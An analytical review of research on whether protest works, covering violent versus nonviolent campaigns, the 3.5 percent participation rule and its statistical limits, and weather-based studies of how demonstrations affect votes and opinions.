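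Opposition groups don't choose their methods at random. A government that jails every strike organizer may drive its opponents to take up arms, and it is probably hard to defeat by any method. Suppose that, whatever their methods, 100 campaigns against unstable governments win 70 percent of the time and another 100 against stable governments win 10 percent of the time. If 72 of the first group and 28 of the second are nonviolent, nonviolent campaigns will win 53 percent of the time and violent ones 27 percent. These are almost exactly the real headline figures, even though the choice of method makes no difference in this example.

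Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for several signs of a government's strength, but some aspects, such as a regime's hold on its army, are difficult to measure from outside. They also tried instrumental variables, but Dworschak points out that their instruments included how democratic and how powerful the target state was. Both probably affect a campaign's chances directly, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

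*Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, among ethnic groups that are shut out of power and so all face poor odds. Campaigns made up only of these groups succeeded less often than campaigns made up only of privileged groups. Among the excluded groups, nonviolent campaigns still did better than violent ones. This makes it less likely that ethnic exclusion explains all of nonviolence's advantage, although excluded groups that take up arms may face worse governments than those that don't.

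### Black-led protest in the United States, 1960 to 1972

Protesters in a democracy usually need to win over voters who can see their actions on the news. In *Racial Protest, Violence, and Backlash* (2020), a Niskanen Center podcast episode, the political scientist Omar Wasow describes his study of how Black-led protests in the 1960s affected those voters. He started from two sudden jumps in public concern. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963. By August 1967, about 41 percent were naming crime and disorder instead.

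Wasow argues that the protesters' tactics determined what the news was about. Reporters covered sit-ins and marches as stories about rights, particularly when the police attacked the marchers. They covered riots as stories about disorder, whether or not the police had also been violent. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma, Alabama, partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers on camera.

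To test the idea, he collected about 275,000 front-page headlines. Nonviolent protest on one day predicted headlines about civil rights on the next, and violent protest predicted headlines about riots. He also tested the mismatched pairs, such as nonviolent protest and headlines about riots, and found a significant link in only one of 18 tests. This is good evidence that tactics shaped coverage. However, violent protest did not significantly predict public concern about disorder, perhaps because he had only monthly polls to measure it.

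Wasow then tracked the Democratic share of the presidential vote in each county in 1964, 1968 and 1972. He counted a county as exposed if, in the two years before an election, a protest with at least ten participants (or, in one of his datasets, ten arrests) had taken place within 100 miles of it. He compared each county with itself over time to control for permanent differences between counties. Because he wanted to know how white voters reacted, he ran many of the comparisons only on counties that were at least 90 percent white.

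Exposed counties may have differed from the rest in ways that changed over time, so he also tried to match each one to an unexposed county with a similar population and similar shares of Black, foreign-born and urban residents. He also considered whether the county was in the Deep South. He dropped the counties without a match.

| Comparison | Protests | Change in Democratic vote share |
|---|---|---|
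| Counties over three elections | Nonviolent | +1.6 points |
| Counties over three elections | Violent | −2.2 to −5.4 points |
| Counties in 1968, with statistical adjustments | Violent, April 1968 | −1.6 to −1.8 points |
| Counties in 1968, using rainfall | Violent, April 1968 | −5.6 to −7.9 points |

Matching controls only for differences that a researcher has measured. Counties within 100 miles of a riot were often near a big city, and their voters may have been leaving the Democrats for other reasons, such as rising crime. The gain after nonviolent protest is the less certain finding, because Wasow had no rainfall test or other natural experiment for it. National television probably also spread some of the effect to the unexposed counties, which would make these estimates too small.

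His data also mix injury with property damage, which need to be kept separate on this subject. The main source for violent protests includes events that caused either, so a crowd that broke windows but hurt nobody could count as violent. However, most of the events behind the 1968 estimates were part of a nationwide wave of rioting.

### The rain after King's assassination

On April 4, 1968, a gunman killed Martin Luther King Jr., and 137 violent protests followed, about 95 percent of them within a week. Wasow used that week's rain as Madestam and colleagues used rain on the day of the Tea Party rallies. Rain made a violent protest nearby less likely, and the rainy counties voted more Democratic that November. As a placebo test, he checked the rain from April 1 to 3, before the assassination, and from April 11 to 30, when the riots had mostly ended. Neither was significantly related to the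 vote.

The natural experiment deals with the worry about suburbs quite well, because rain doesn't depend on voters' opinions. But its estimates are three to five times as large as those from the ordinary comparison of counties in 1968. One possible reason is that the riots that rain prevented would have been unusually damaging to the Democrats. A more worrying possibility is that rain also affected the vote in some other way, and the method magnified the resulting error.

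For example, rain probably kept people away from peaceful vigils and memorial marches that week as well as from riots. If those gatherings changed votes, Wasow's estimate for the riots would include their effect. He couldn't easily check this, because his source for nonviolent protest recorded few events that month. One week also contains only a handful of separate storms. He tested two placebo periods, while Madestam and colleagues tested 627 other days, so his study provides much less evidence of how often storms produce a pattern like this by chance. The direction of the effect is credible, since it is the same with all his methods, but its size is uncertain.

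Wasow then simulated the 1968 election without the assassination and the 137 violent protests. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75 percent of 10,000 runs. This figure depends on two generous assumptions. The simulation takes all of Humphrey's extra votes from Nixon rather than from George Wallace, a segregationist who ran as a third candidate. It also treats the effect of the riots as close to two points in every run, though his estimates range from 1.6 to 7.9 points.

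Losing an election is also different from losing on policy. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1968, which included fair housing rules and measures against rioting, a week after King's assassination. In the podcast interview, Wasow accepts that the riots may have created urgency, but he says nobody can separate this from sympathy for King. He adds that the landmark laws of 1964 and 1965 followed long periods of nonviolent action. They did, but that doesn't show that Congress would have rejected those laws if some protesters had rioted.

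Ryan Enos, a political scientist at Harvard, praised the study's attempt to identify cause and effect but told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and that the riots were far more destructive than those of 2020. Wasow notes that his results come from a period with more than 750 violent protests, and that a smaller number might have had a different effect or none.

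### Experiments and contrary evidence

Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled the results of experiments in which people read about nonviolent or violent protest. On average, those who read about nonviolent protest were more likely to say they supported the cause than those who read about violent protest. These experiments avoid the problem that the places where riots break out are unusual. They also support Wasow's explanation of why white voters turned away, though they measure what people say just after reading a story.

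Some research on real riots found the opposite. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) studied the 1992 Los Angeles riot, which began after a jury failed to convict police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. They found that the riot mobilized some voters and shifted the vote in a liberal direction on some education ballot measures.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Wasow, who measured votes for president and mostly studied overwhelmingly white counties up to 100 miles from a riot, where people knew of it mainly from the news. Enos and his colleagues studied a diverse city voting on its own schools. A riot could bring sympathetic residents out to vote and also frighten voters two hours' drive away. Similarly, research on the 1960s riots links them to higher spending on policing and, in some circumstances, on welfare.

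In a separate study of the 2020 protests over George Floyd's death, Shuman and colleagues concluded that limited violence can sometimes increase support for a movement's policy goals among people who are otherwise resistant to them. This fits the argument in their review that such people concede mainly to end the disruption. But these protests combined a little violence with an enormous peaceful movement, and the killing itself had already changed many people's opinions, so the result doesn't show that a small peaceful campaign would gain anything by adding a riot.

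## Does a movement win once 3.5 percent of the population takes part?

Many organizers now say a movement needs 3.5 percent of the population to take part, which is about 12 million people in the United States. Erica Chenoweth took that figure from the same list of maximalist campaigns as the 53 percent success rate, and used it to describe how the largest campaigns had ended.

### From a talk to a slogan

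The political scientist Mark Lichbach had already proposed a 5 percent rule in *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995). Kyle Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, traces the 3.5 percent figure to a workshop for activists that Chenoweth was preparing after *Why Civil Resistance Works* came out. Chenoweth made the figure public in a 2013 talk in Boulder, Colorado, *The success of nonviolent civil resistance*, saying that no campaign between 1900 and 2006 had failed after achieving "active and sustained participation" by 3.5 percent of the population, and that many had won with far fewer people.

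The claim soon had several versions. According to TEDxBoulder's notice for the talk, *Erica Chenoweth* (2013), no government had withstood such a challenge without "accommodating the movement" or, in extreme cases, disintegrating. This version is easier to satisfy, because a government can accommodate a movement without giving it what it wants. David Robson's BBC article *The '3.5% rule'* (2019), later reprinted by Transcend, took the figure to a much larger audience. In it, Chenoweth described participation "during a peak event", which is different from sustained participation.

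Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that launched in 2018 and soon had groups in more than 60 countries, built its strategy around the 3.5 percent figure. Matthews, a member of the movement, collected its statements. The American branch claimed on its website that research "shows conclusively" that governments concede or collapse once 3.5 percent of people join sustained resistance. A video by the New York group carried the caption "3.5% Participation = Always Successful". Gail Bradbrook, a co-founder, put the requirement at 1 to 3.4 percent, a range that Chenoweth's claim doesn't support.

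Matthews thinks the rule spread because it was simple and gave people hope, and because founders with academic training vouched for it. He compares it to the imitation shantytowns that American students built on campus in the 1980s to get their colleges to sell investments linked to South Africa. Other students copied the tactic after seeing the press coverage. The sociologist Sarah Soule later found that colleges with shantytowns divested more slowly than colleges without them. The shantytowns didn't necessarily cause the delay, since students may have built them where administrators were already stubborn. But the students who copied the tactic couldn't yet know whether it worked, so they judged it by the attention it got.

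American opponents of President Donald Trump have adopted the figure too. Organizers often say "We're trying to reach 3.5 percent" before a big demonstration, according to The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?* (2026).

### What Chenoweth counted

Peak participation is the number of people at a campaign's largest event, divided by the population. Chenoweth, quoted by Commons Library, an online collection for activists, explains that the count usually came from a mass demonstration or, for an armed campaign, from the largest number of fighters. People who stayed at home during a strike, or banged pots from their windows, are therefore hard to include. Attendance at different events isn't added together. If 100,000 people march on each of four Saturdays in a country of ten million, the campaign's peak is 1 percent, even if nobody marches twice.

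Many activists have missed this distinction. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group, corrected its own use of the figure and pointed to the American protests after George Floyd's death, the largest wave of protest the country had seen. Between 15 and 26 million people, well over 3.5 percent of the population, took part at some point that summer, but not all on the same day, so the protests may not have passed the threshold as Chenoweth measured it.

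The numbers behind the 3.5 percent figure are also rough. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) points out that they come from accounts of very different movements, in different languages and kinds of media. Crowd sizes are hard to estimate even from a helicopter, and for many of these campaigns researchers had only old newspapers and memoirs.

### Ten campaigns and no failures

The strength of the claim depends on how many campaigns exceeded 3.5 percent. At most ten did, at least in the edition of the data used in *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy*, an article in Convergence, a magazine for left-wing organizers. According to the article, the eleventh-largest uprising in the dataset was the First Intifada, the Palestinian revolt against Israeli occupation, which involved 3.45 percent of the population at its peak in 1990. The researchers recorded it as a failure.

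Ten successes in a row don't show that such campaigns always succeed. If campaigns of this size failed 10 percent of the time, the chance that all ten would succeed is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent.

Statisticians usually ask how high the failure rate could be before a perfect record became implausible, meaning that it would occur less than 5 percent of the time. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of campaigns, the limit is where

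(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For ten campaigns, the upper limit on the failure rate, *p*, is about 26 percent, so the perfect record is compatible with one large campaign in four failing. With twenty campaigns above the 3.5 percent line, the limit would still be 14 percent. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the limit near 3/*n*, which gives 30 percent for ten campaigns because the shortcut is accurate only for larger numbers.

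This calculation still overstates the evidence for the rule, because it assumes that Chenoweth chose 3.5 percent before looking at the results. In any set of campaigns, no campaign larger than the largest failure can have failed. The largest failure in these data, the Intifada, reached 3.45 percent, so a threshold of 3.5 percent has no failures above it. A threshold just below the Intifada would have one failure among eleven campaigns, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 36 percent.

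Convergence calculates that the Intifada would have crossed the threshold with 152,000 participants instead of 150,000. Crowd estimates from 1990 are not that precise. If the researchers had used a slightly higher figure for that one uprising, their data would not have supported a 3.5 percent rule.

The record is still good evidence that very large campaigns do better than average. If they succeeded only 53 percent of the time, like nonviolent campaigns in general, ten successes in a row would happen about once in 570 attempts. The evidence is a bit weaker if several of the ten won for a shared reason. Estonia's Singing Revolution, for example, passed the threshold while Soviet power was collapsing across eastern Europe.

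### Chenoweth's corrections

In a short paper from April 2020, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth calls the figure a descriptive statistic and a rule of thumb. Chenoweth argues that momentum, organization, strategic leadership and the ability to keep going are probably as important as size and often come before it.

Chenoweth also reported an exception in Bahrain, where a movement that began in 2011 failed decisively although over 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. More than 100,000 people marched through the capital that February. The next month, Saudi Arabia sent troops to support the government, which then crushed the uprising. Chenoweth's 2013 talk suggests one reason why the movement's size didn't help. A Serbian policeman who refused to shoot at demonstrators in 2000 explained that he knew his children would be in the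 crowd, a worry that foreign soldiers would not have.

Brunei is another exception, but the revolt that failed there in 1962 was armed. The New European (2023) adds Hong Kong, where two million of about seven million people protested. Most of them were demanding free elections and an inquiry into the police, not independence, so researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the campaign was maximalist. Its failure, with far more than 3.5 percent of the population taking part, is still a reason to doubt that the threshold guarantees success.

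Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5 percent of the population. Combining published figures gives a rough estimate of how many fell short. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* describes 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns in a version of the dataset. If 53 percent succeeded, there were about 56 successes, and at most ten of those reached 3.5 percent. By this estimate, more than 80 percent of the successful campaigns were smaller, and nearly half of the smaller campaigns succeeded.

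The rule is still misunderstood, even at Chenoweth's own university. A Harvard Kennedy School article describes it as meaning that most successful movements tend to have mobilized at least 3.5 percent of the population, but Chenoweth found that most mobilized less.

### Why a threshold can appear without being a cause

Imagine campaigns against dictators in 100 countries. In 40 of them the army is ready to desert the government, and in the other 60 it is loyal. In the 40, people hear rumours of this from relatives in uniform and feel safe enough to march, and in ten of these countries the crowd passes 3.5 percent of the population. The army then deserts in all 40, whatever the size of the crowd, and all 40 campaigns win. In the other 60 countries people are too frightened to come out in large numbers, and every campaign fails.

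In this example, crowds are a symptom of a weak government and have no effect themselves. A researcher who looked only at crowd sizes would still find that no campaign above 3.5 percent had ever failed and that 30 of the 40 winners never reached that level. Both findings match the real data.

People also join campaigns that look likely to win. In the 2013 talk, Chenoweth imagined a neighbour in a repressive country inviting someone to a demonstration. Most people would look out of the window first, stay in if they saw six protesters, and perhaps join if they saw 6,000. In *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (2025), an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, Chenoweth said this process helped bring down East Germany, where crowds grew enormously within days once people realized that the government was fragile. A campaign may therefore reach its peak size when it is already close to winning,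 partly because people expect it to win.

Crowds probably do have some effect, because they disrupt the economy and may encourage defections. Political scientists who studied leaders' departures between 1945 and 2006 concluded that nonviolent campaigns are better at unseating leaders because they attract more participants. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* reports that average peak participation rose from 2 percent of the population in the 1980s to 2.7 percent in the 1990s, then declined at roughly the same time as success rates. But movements may have shrunk for the same reasons they became less successful, such as governments learning how to divide them.

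This evidence doesn't suggest that a campaign's chances of success jump at a particular size. They may rise steadily as more people join, so that going from 1 to 2 percent of the population helps about as much as going from 3 to 4. There were too few very large campaigns for researchers to distinguish a steady rise from a sudden one.

Aiming for 3.5 percent could also weaken any link between participation and success. The campaigns in the data reached their size before anyone had heard of the rule, mostly without the internet, and usually after years of organizing. Social media has made it much easier to gather 3.5 percent of a population than it was 50 or 100 years ago (PBS, 2023). A crowd that gathers because of a popular video may be just as large, but its size doesn't show that the movement has local groups, trained leaders or allies in the army. Chenoweth has warned that nobody knows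 whether the rule will hold once people try to reach the threshold on purpose. Rupert Read, a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, similarly argued in 2019 that movements that passed 3.5 percent had been trying to appeal to most of their country and reached the threshold as a side effect.

### Reforms in democracies

Matthews's main objection is that Chenoweth's list leaves out reform campaigns like Extinction Rebellion's. The list contains no nonviolent campaign from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy. When an interviewer asked in 2016 whether nonviolence had the same advantage in campaigns for reform, Chenoweth replied, "we don't know yet".

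There are good reasons to expect a difference between dictatorships and democracies. A dictator's rule depends on people continuing to obey him, and when a crowd demands his resignation he can shoot, leave or wait. Matthews observes that an elected government has more choices. It can adopt part of the demand, offer the movement's leaders a seat on a committee, or restrict where people may protest. It can also claim a mandate from voters, who outnumber the marchers. A prime minister whose party won 40 percent of the vote may see no threat in 3.5 percent of the public marching, particularly if most of the marchers voted for someone else.

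An estimated 170,000 people in New Zealand, 3.5 percent of the population, joined a climate strike on September 27, 2019. Few reform movements in democracies have reached that share. Greenpeace's New Zealand branch announced that this was "enough to change our world". Parliament passed a major climate law six weeks later, but the government had already introduced the bill in May. One case can't show whether the strike helped pass the law.

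Matthews also argues that the rule distracted Extinction Rebellion from better strategies, such as lobbying or direct action against fossil fuel companies. His evidence for this is much thinner. He shows that the movement misread the research, but he doesn't compare the results of the different strategies, and disrupting capital cities might still work for reasons unrelated to the 3.5 percent rule.

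### No Kings

The "No Kings" rallies against Trump's administration are the largest recent test of whether organizers can reach 3.5 percent of the population by aiming for it. Organizers have held the rallies in thousands of places at once, so each turnout estimate is the sum of many crowds on a single day. The shares below assume a population of 343 million.

| Date | Estimate | Who gives it | Share of population |
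|---|---|---|---|
| June 14, 2025 | 2 to 4.8 million | Chenoweth's team | 0.6 to 1.4% |
| June 14, 2025 | 5 million | Center for American Progress | 1.5% |
| October 18, 2025 | 7 million | Center for American Progress | 2.0% |
| March 28, 2026 | 8 million | Center for American Progress | 2.3% |

Only the top row comes from researchers who count crowds systematically, Chenoweth's team at the Crowd Counting Consortium, which has done so since 2017. The other estimates appear in the Center for American Progress' *As Americans Deepen Their Nonviolent Mobilization* (2026), which doesn't identify who made them. The Center is a liberal advocacy organization that wants the protests to grow, and the figure it gives for June is above the researchers' range. If its March figure is too high by the same proportion, the real turnout that day was between 3.2 and 7.7 million, or 0.9 to 2.2 percent of the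 population. All of these figures are below the 3.5 percent threshold.

The Center predicted that 12 million people in the country might soon be "engaged in multiple forms of nonviolent mobilization". That total would combine marchers with people taking part in other ways, so reaching it would not be the same achievement.

A turnout of 12 million on one day also might not signal support as broad as in the historical campaigns. Chenoweth regards a huge crowd as a sign of much wider support among people who stay at home. But Saskia Brechenmacher and Shreya Joshi (2026), in *Protests Like No Kings Can Only Go So Far to Stem Authoritarianism*, cite polls in which over 90 percent of the protesters in June and October identified as left-leaning and had voted Democratic in 2024. In a later survey, just under half of Americans approved of the protests, and fewer than one in ten of those who approved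 were Republicans. Twelve million is about a sixth of the 75 million people who voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, in 2024, so the movement could pass 3.5 percent without winning over any of the president's supporters.

There are some signs that protest is spreading beyond Democratic areas. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School (2025), Chenoweth reported that about 38 percent of American counties had at least one protest in June 2025. In areas that had voted strongly for Trump, participation rose from 2 people per 10,000 in his first term to 7 in his second. The national average was 65 per 10,000. Chenoweth couldn't yet tell whether residents had changed their minds or different people now lived there.

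Officials may learn more from a small protest in a hostile place than from a large one in New York. Chenoweth told Krugman about Gillette, Wyoming, where about 175 protesters faced counter-protesters shouting "Heil Hitler" in June 2025. The protesters came out again in October, knowing what to expect. Turning out despite such hostility can impress a local politician, although 175 people hardly affect a national percentage.

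It is also hard to say what would count as winning. Brechenmacher and Joshi note that the movement has deliberately avoided specific policy goals to hold a broad coalition together. The Center for American Progress lists demands including an end to the war in Iran and limits on sending soldiers and immigration agents into cities. Without one stated goal, researchers using Chenoweth's method couldn't record a success or a failure.

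The Center argues that the protests have already forced concessions. In December 2025 the administration began sending thousands of federal agents to Minneapolis and St. Paul to enforce immigration law, and two people died in shootings. Residents held a one-day strike, tracked the agents and took food to neighbours. Companies, police associations, religious leaders and some Republican politicians then called on the government to scale back the operation or withdraw. The administration reduced the number of agents, and Trump dismissed Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary.

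The campaign in Minnesota probably contributed to the withdrawal, since the government gave way on the issue the residents were pressing after some of its own allies had turned against the operation. But the deaths alone could have made the operation hard to defend. The case doesn't support a national threshold either, because the pressure was concentrated in one state and began to work before the rallies of March 28. The New Arab suggests that other events might show an indirect effect, including the decision of 36 Republican members of Congress to retire. But politicians retire for many reasons, so the retirements are weak evidence without a comparison to earlier years.

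Evidence from other countries suggests that rallies alone are unlikely to be enough. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a study of 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which a government began dismantling democracy. Nearly 70 percent ended in authoritarian rule. Brechenmacher and Joshi contrast Georgia with Poland. In Georgia, tens of thousands protested from 2023, but a divided opposition failed to offer voters a clear alternative, and the government increased its control. In Poland, civic groups followed mass protests with campaigns to get young people to vote in the 2023 election, and the government lost power.

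A government can give way quickly when the right people refuse to cooperate, as happened in South Korea. After President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in late 2024, trade unions called people to the parliament that night, and by morning they could credibly threaten a general strike. Chenoweth told Krugman that this helped convince the generals and others around Yoon that the plan would not work. He withdrew the order, and parliament later impeached him with votes from his own party. These are a few well-known cases that the researchers selected, so they can't show how often such pressure succeeds. But they suggest that who takes part, and what they can refuse to do, may matter more than whether the crowd reaches a particular percentage.

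## Do demonstrations change opinions and votes?

Between 440,000 and 810,000 people, about 0.2 percent of the US population, attended the first national Tea Party rallies on April 15, 2009. That was far below 3.5 percent, but Madestam and colleagues estimate that the rallies brought the Republican Party millions of votes in the November 2010 congressional elections. Researchers have since used the weather to study three other mass demonstrations in the United States, all peaceful or mostly peaceful, and reported effects each time. But Gethin and Pons found minimal effects on opinions and votes after 13 of 14 waves of American protest.

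### The Tea Party rallies

Madestam and colleagues studied the Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009, by comparing 588 counties where it rained that day with 2,170 dry ones, adjusting for population, past votes and how often it normally rains there. Rain roughly halved attendance. In a county of 100,000 people, it kept about 82 people at home, and about 1,040 fewer people voted Republican in the midterm elections nineteen months later. The study estimates that each additional protester led to 12.59 more Republican votes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 21.

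The Democrats won about as many votes in rainy counties as in dry ones, but the Republican share of the vote was 1.55 points higher in the dry counties.

The researchers also used a survey of about 1,140 people from October 2010. On average, 12 percent of respondents strongly supported the Tea Party, and the share was about 6 percentage points higher in districts that had stayed dry. People in dry districts were also more likely to oppose higher taxes on large incomes and to say they would vote. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on votes, because the combined effect on beliefs shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured rain only at weather stations near the centre of each district.

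Members of Congress seem to have responded too. The American Conservative Union, a lobbying group, scores them from 0 to 100 on how often they vote its way. In 2010, members from dry districts scored three to four points higher than members from rainy ones, or about one extra conservative vote out of 24. Democrats from dry districts were also about nine percentage points more likely to retire, but only about 12 of the 256 Democrats retired, so a few personal decisions could have produced that gap.

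The placebo tests weaken the individual results. A gap in vote share as large as 1.55 points would arise by chance about 2.5 percent of the time by the usual formula, but 9 percent of the time according to the placebo test on other April days. The results are more convincing together, because when the effects are averaged across all outcomes, from donations to votes in Congress, no placebo day produced as strong an effect in the expected direction. The rallies therefore probably helped the Republicans, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

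### How one protester can add more than one vote

Most of the twelve extra votes per protester must have come from people who weren't at the rally, because each protester has only one vote and most Tea Party protesters would probably have voted Republican anyway.

The political economist Susanne Lohmann theorizes that protests work by informing politicians, who learn from the size of a crowd what voters want. Madestam and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because politicians can allow for rain when they interpret the size of a crowd. Even if some politicians didn't, they would learn about their voters in other ways over the following months, and the gap between rainy and dry districts would shrink. The gap in how members of Congress voted was no smaller in 2010 than in 2009.

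The researchers think the rallies more likely created activists. For every 1,000 extra protesters in 2009, their estimates imply about 93 more local organizers by July 2010 and nearly 800 more people at the next year's rallies. Organizers hold meetings, recruit neighbours and telephone voters. If they produced all the extra votes, each would account for about 135, which is a lot for a volunteer. However, the researchers counted only people with a profile on one of five Tea Party websites, so there were probably more organizers. Protesters who never became organizers may also have persuaded friends. Habit could explain why people came back the next year, but not why there were more extra votes than protesters.

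The estimate of twelve votes per protester may be too high, because it depends on how many people the rain kept at home. The researchers averaged attendance counts from three sources. If they had used the highest count for each place, rain would have kept away about twice as many people, and the same number of missing votes would be about six per protester. Their national estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes also implies about seven per protester.

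Rain also cut local newspaper coverage of the Tea Party by 20 to 25 percent that week. The gap mostly disappeared afterwards, except on a few dates such as the April 2010 rallies, so it probably explains only a small part of the missing votes.

### Earth Day, 1970

About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day on April 22, 1970, according to Notre Dame Magazine. Many of them cleaned up rivers or attended teach-ins, so a study of Earth Day measures the effect of mass participation more than the effect of protest alone.

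*Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy 2023) compared places that had unusually bad weather on the first Earth Day, in 1970, with places that had better weather. People in the places with bad weather were less supportive of environmental protection 10 to 20 years later, especially if they had been of school age in 1970. Those places also had more carbon monoxide in the air, and babies born there in the following decades had a greater risk of birth defects.

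Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed this study and the other natural experiments on protest. Dickens discloses a 2024 donation to PauseAI US, which organizes protests, and a preference for the conclusion that protests work. Dickens rescaled the Earth Day results to show the effect of one rainy day. Among all respondents, support for the environment was 0.9 points higher without the rain, with a margin of error of about one point, so the true effect could be zero. Among people who were under 20 at the time, it was 1.7 points higher, with a margin of 1.2.

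Hungerman and Moorthy's placebo tests worked better than those for the Tea Party. Rain on other days around April 22 didn't predict birth defects or support for environmental spending. Across hundreds of other dates, rain produced effects as large as the real one about as often as the usual formula predicted would happen by chance.

The explanation for the birth defects is less convincing. It requires that Earth Day made people care more about pollution, that their concern reduced local pollution, and that cleaner air or water protected babies. But of the five pollutants measured, only carbon monoxide showed a significant effect, and two moved slightly in the wrong direction. The evidence for a reduction in birth defects is therefore stronger than the evidence for the drop in pollution that should have caused it. This could be because pollution is difficult to measure, but it could also mean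 that something other than Earth Day was responsible.

### The Women's March, 2017

More than four million people joined the Women's March in January 2017, the day after Donald Trump became president. The economists Magdalena Larreboure and Felipe González (2021) studied whether it helped women who ran for Congress in 2018.

The researchers planned to use rain, but it had little effect on how many people marched. They instead used a computer procedure to choose, from many weather measures, the combination that best predicted attendance. They estimated that for each additional 1 percent of the population that marched, the vote share of women and other under-represented candidates rose by about 12.7 points. Turnout also rose, and women gained in both parties.

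The procedure makes this result harder to trust. With enough measures of temperature, wind and rain, some will match attendance by coincidence. If a type of weather happened to be common that day in cities where support for women candidates was already growing, the estimate would include that growth, which using weather was meant to prevent. Dickens rates the study's quality as medium, one step below the Tea Party and Earth Day studies, out of caution about the complicated method. Dickens also credits those two studies, but not this one, with using placebo dates to check for coincidences.

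### The protests of 2020

Klein Teeselink and Melios estimated that the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote rose by 3.3 points for each additional 1 percent of a county's population that protested after George Floyd's death. Their model allowed for neighbouring counties influencing each other, and without this the estimate was 11.9 points.

More seriously, their placebo test failed. According to Dickens, rain in six of the nine other periods they tested also produced statistically significant results. Rain in the two weeks from April 29, a month before the protests began, appeared to affect the November vote almost as much as rain during the protests.

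Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that this is partly because counties with a wet June have often had a wet April too. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if wet counties were moving towards or away from the Democrats for another reason. Dickens couldn't rule that out and excluded the study from the main calculations.

Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman, in a study that Gethin and Pons cite, found that Americans' views on race became much more liberal after Floyd's death, but no more so in places with more protests. This is another reason to doubt that local protests changed the result. The video and the television coverage reached people everywhere, so their effects are very difficult to separate.

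### Fridays for Future

The best European evidence on votes concerns Fridays for Future, the school strikes for stronger climate policies. Maria Waldinger and colleagues used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each area of Germany had joined the strikes, and found that the Green Party gained more votes where more people had joined. Most of the strikers were too young to vote, so the extra votes came from other people, probably including some of their parents. This would be another way for a protester to influence more than one vote, although the effects of school strikes may differ from those of adult rallies.

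Gethin and Pons list the German study among several that found protests moving local votes towards the party closest to the movement. The study's main difficulty is that pupils were probably more likely to strike in areas that were already becoming greener. The researchers tried several ways to separate the strikes from this trend, but pupils choose whether to strike, so strikes don't vary by chance as the weather does. The German survey research mentioned earlier found that concern about climate change rose after protests, but it covered only the two weeks after each one, so it can't show whether the increase lasted until an election.

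### Fourteen waves of protest

The studies above each examine one famous movement. Gethin and Pons instead started from about 110,000 protests that the Crowd Counting Consortium recorded in the United States between January 2017 and May 2022. They sorted most of them by topic, looked for sudden jumps in the number of protests or protesters, and identified 14 waves on subjects such as guns, immigration, climate change and race. The smallest wave drew fewer than 30,000 people in its first two weeks, and the largest, the Women's March, drew more than four million. All 14 supported liberal causes, so the list has no close equivalent to the Tea Party.

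The researchers had unusually frequent data on what happened next, drawn from about 400,000 tweets, daily Google searches and a survey that questioned about 1,000 adults every day for a year and a half. They compared counties and also made a national before-and-after comparison, once for all the waves and once for the six that no shocking event had triggered.

In the April 2024 version of their paper, tweets and searches about the protesters' issue jumped when a wave of protests began and returned to normal within two weeks. The share of people nationwide who named the issue as one of the three most important problems also rose. But it barely rose in the six waves without a triggering event, and it rose no more in counties with more protest. The triggering events probably did more than the protests to make people think the issue was important.

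Views on policy, approval of the president, vote intentions and plans to vote hardly changed. For most of these outcomes the researchers report "precise null effects", meaning that the estimates were close to zero with narrow margins of error. This is more informative than a null result from a small study. The survey could still have missed a small change after a single wave of protests. Interviews from the two weeks before and the two weeks after would include about 14,000 people each, and the margin of error on the difference would be a little over one percentage point.

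The revised paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, adds data on official election results and politicians' behaviour. It again finds limited effects, except from the protests over Floyd's death, which increased support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues. It also finds that protests generally don't cause a backlash unless they become violent, which fits Wasow's findings on the 1960s.

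Gethin and Pons suggest that the 2020 protests had more effect because they were "transgressive", meaning protesters broke the usual rules, unlike those at lawful marches. Their evidence is thin because it comes from one exception among 14 protest waves. The shock of George Floyd's killing or the unusually heavy news coverage could also explain the difference. Size probably doesn't explain it, because the Women's Marches of 2017 and 2018 and the March for Our Lives, a 2018 protest for gun control, were larger and changed little. Even the estimated effect of the 2020 protests on opinions varied with the statistical method in the April 2024 version of their paper.

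### Pooling the studies

A 2022 literature review by James Özden and Sam Glover, published by the protest research group Social Change Lab, is one of several attempts to combine the positive studies into an overall answer. They had strong confidence that protests can have significant short-term effects, and medium confidence that they can shift votes by 2 to 5 percent. They had low confidence in effects on policy because the evidence was mixed.

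A reader commenting on the group's post, *Protest movements how effective are they*, objected that many significant results prove little by themselves. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of a tactic that did nothing, about 50 would find a significant effect by chance. The reader also argued that in the group's surveys of the British public before and after protests, people who had heard about a protest might give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

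Dickens wrote the 2025 review partly to check Social Change Lab's work and concluded that the group had sometimes overstated individual studies but that its general claims were fair. Dickens then pooled two estimates of how protest changes votes, from the studies of the Tea Party and the Women's March. Both estimates give the percentage points of vote share gained for each additional 1 percent of the population that protests.

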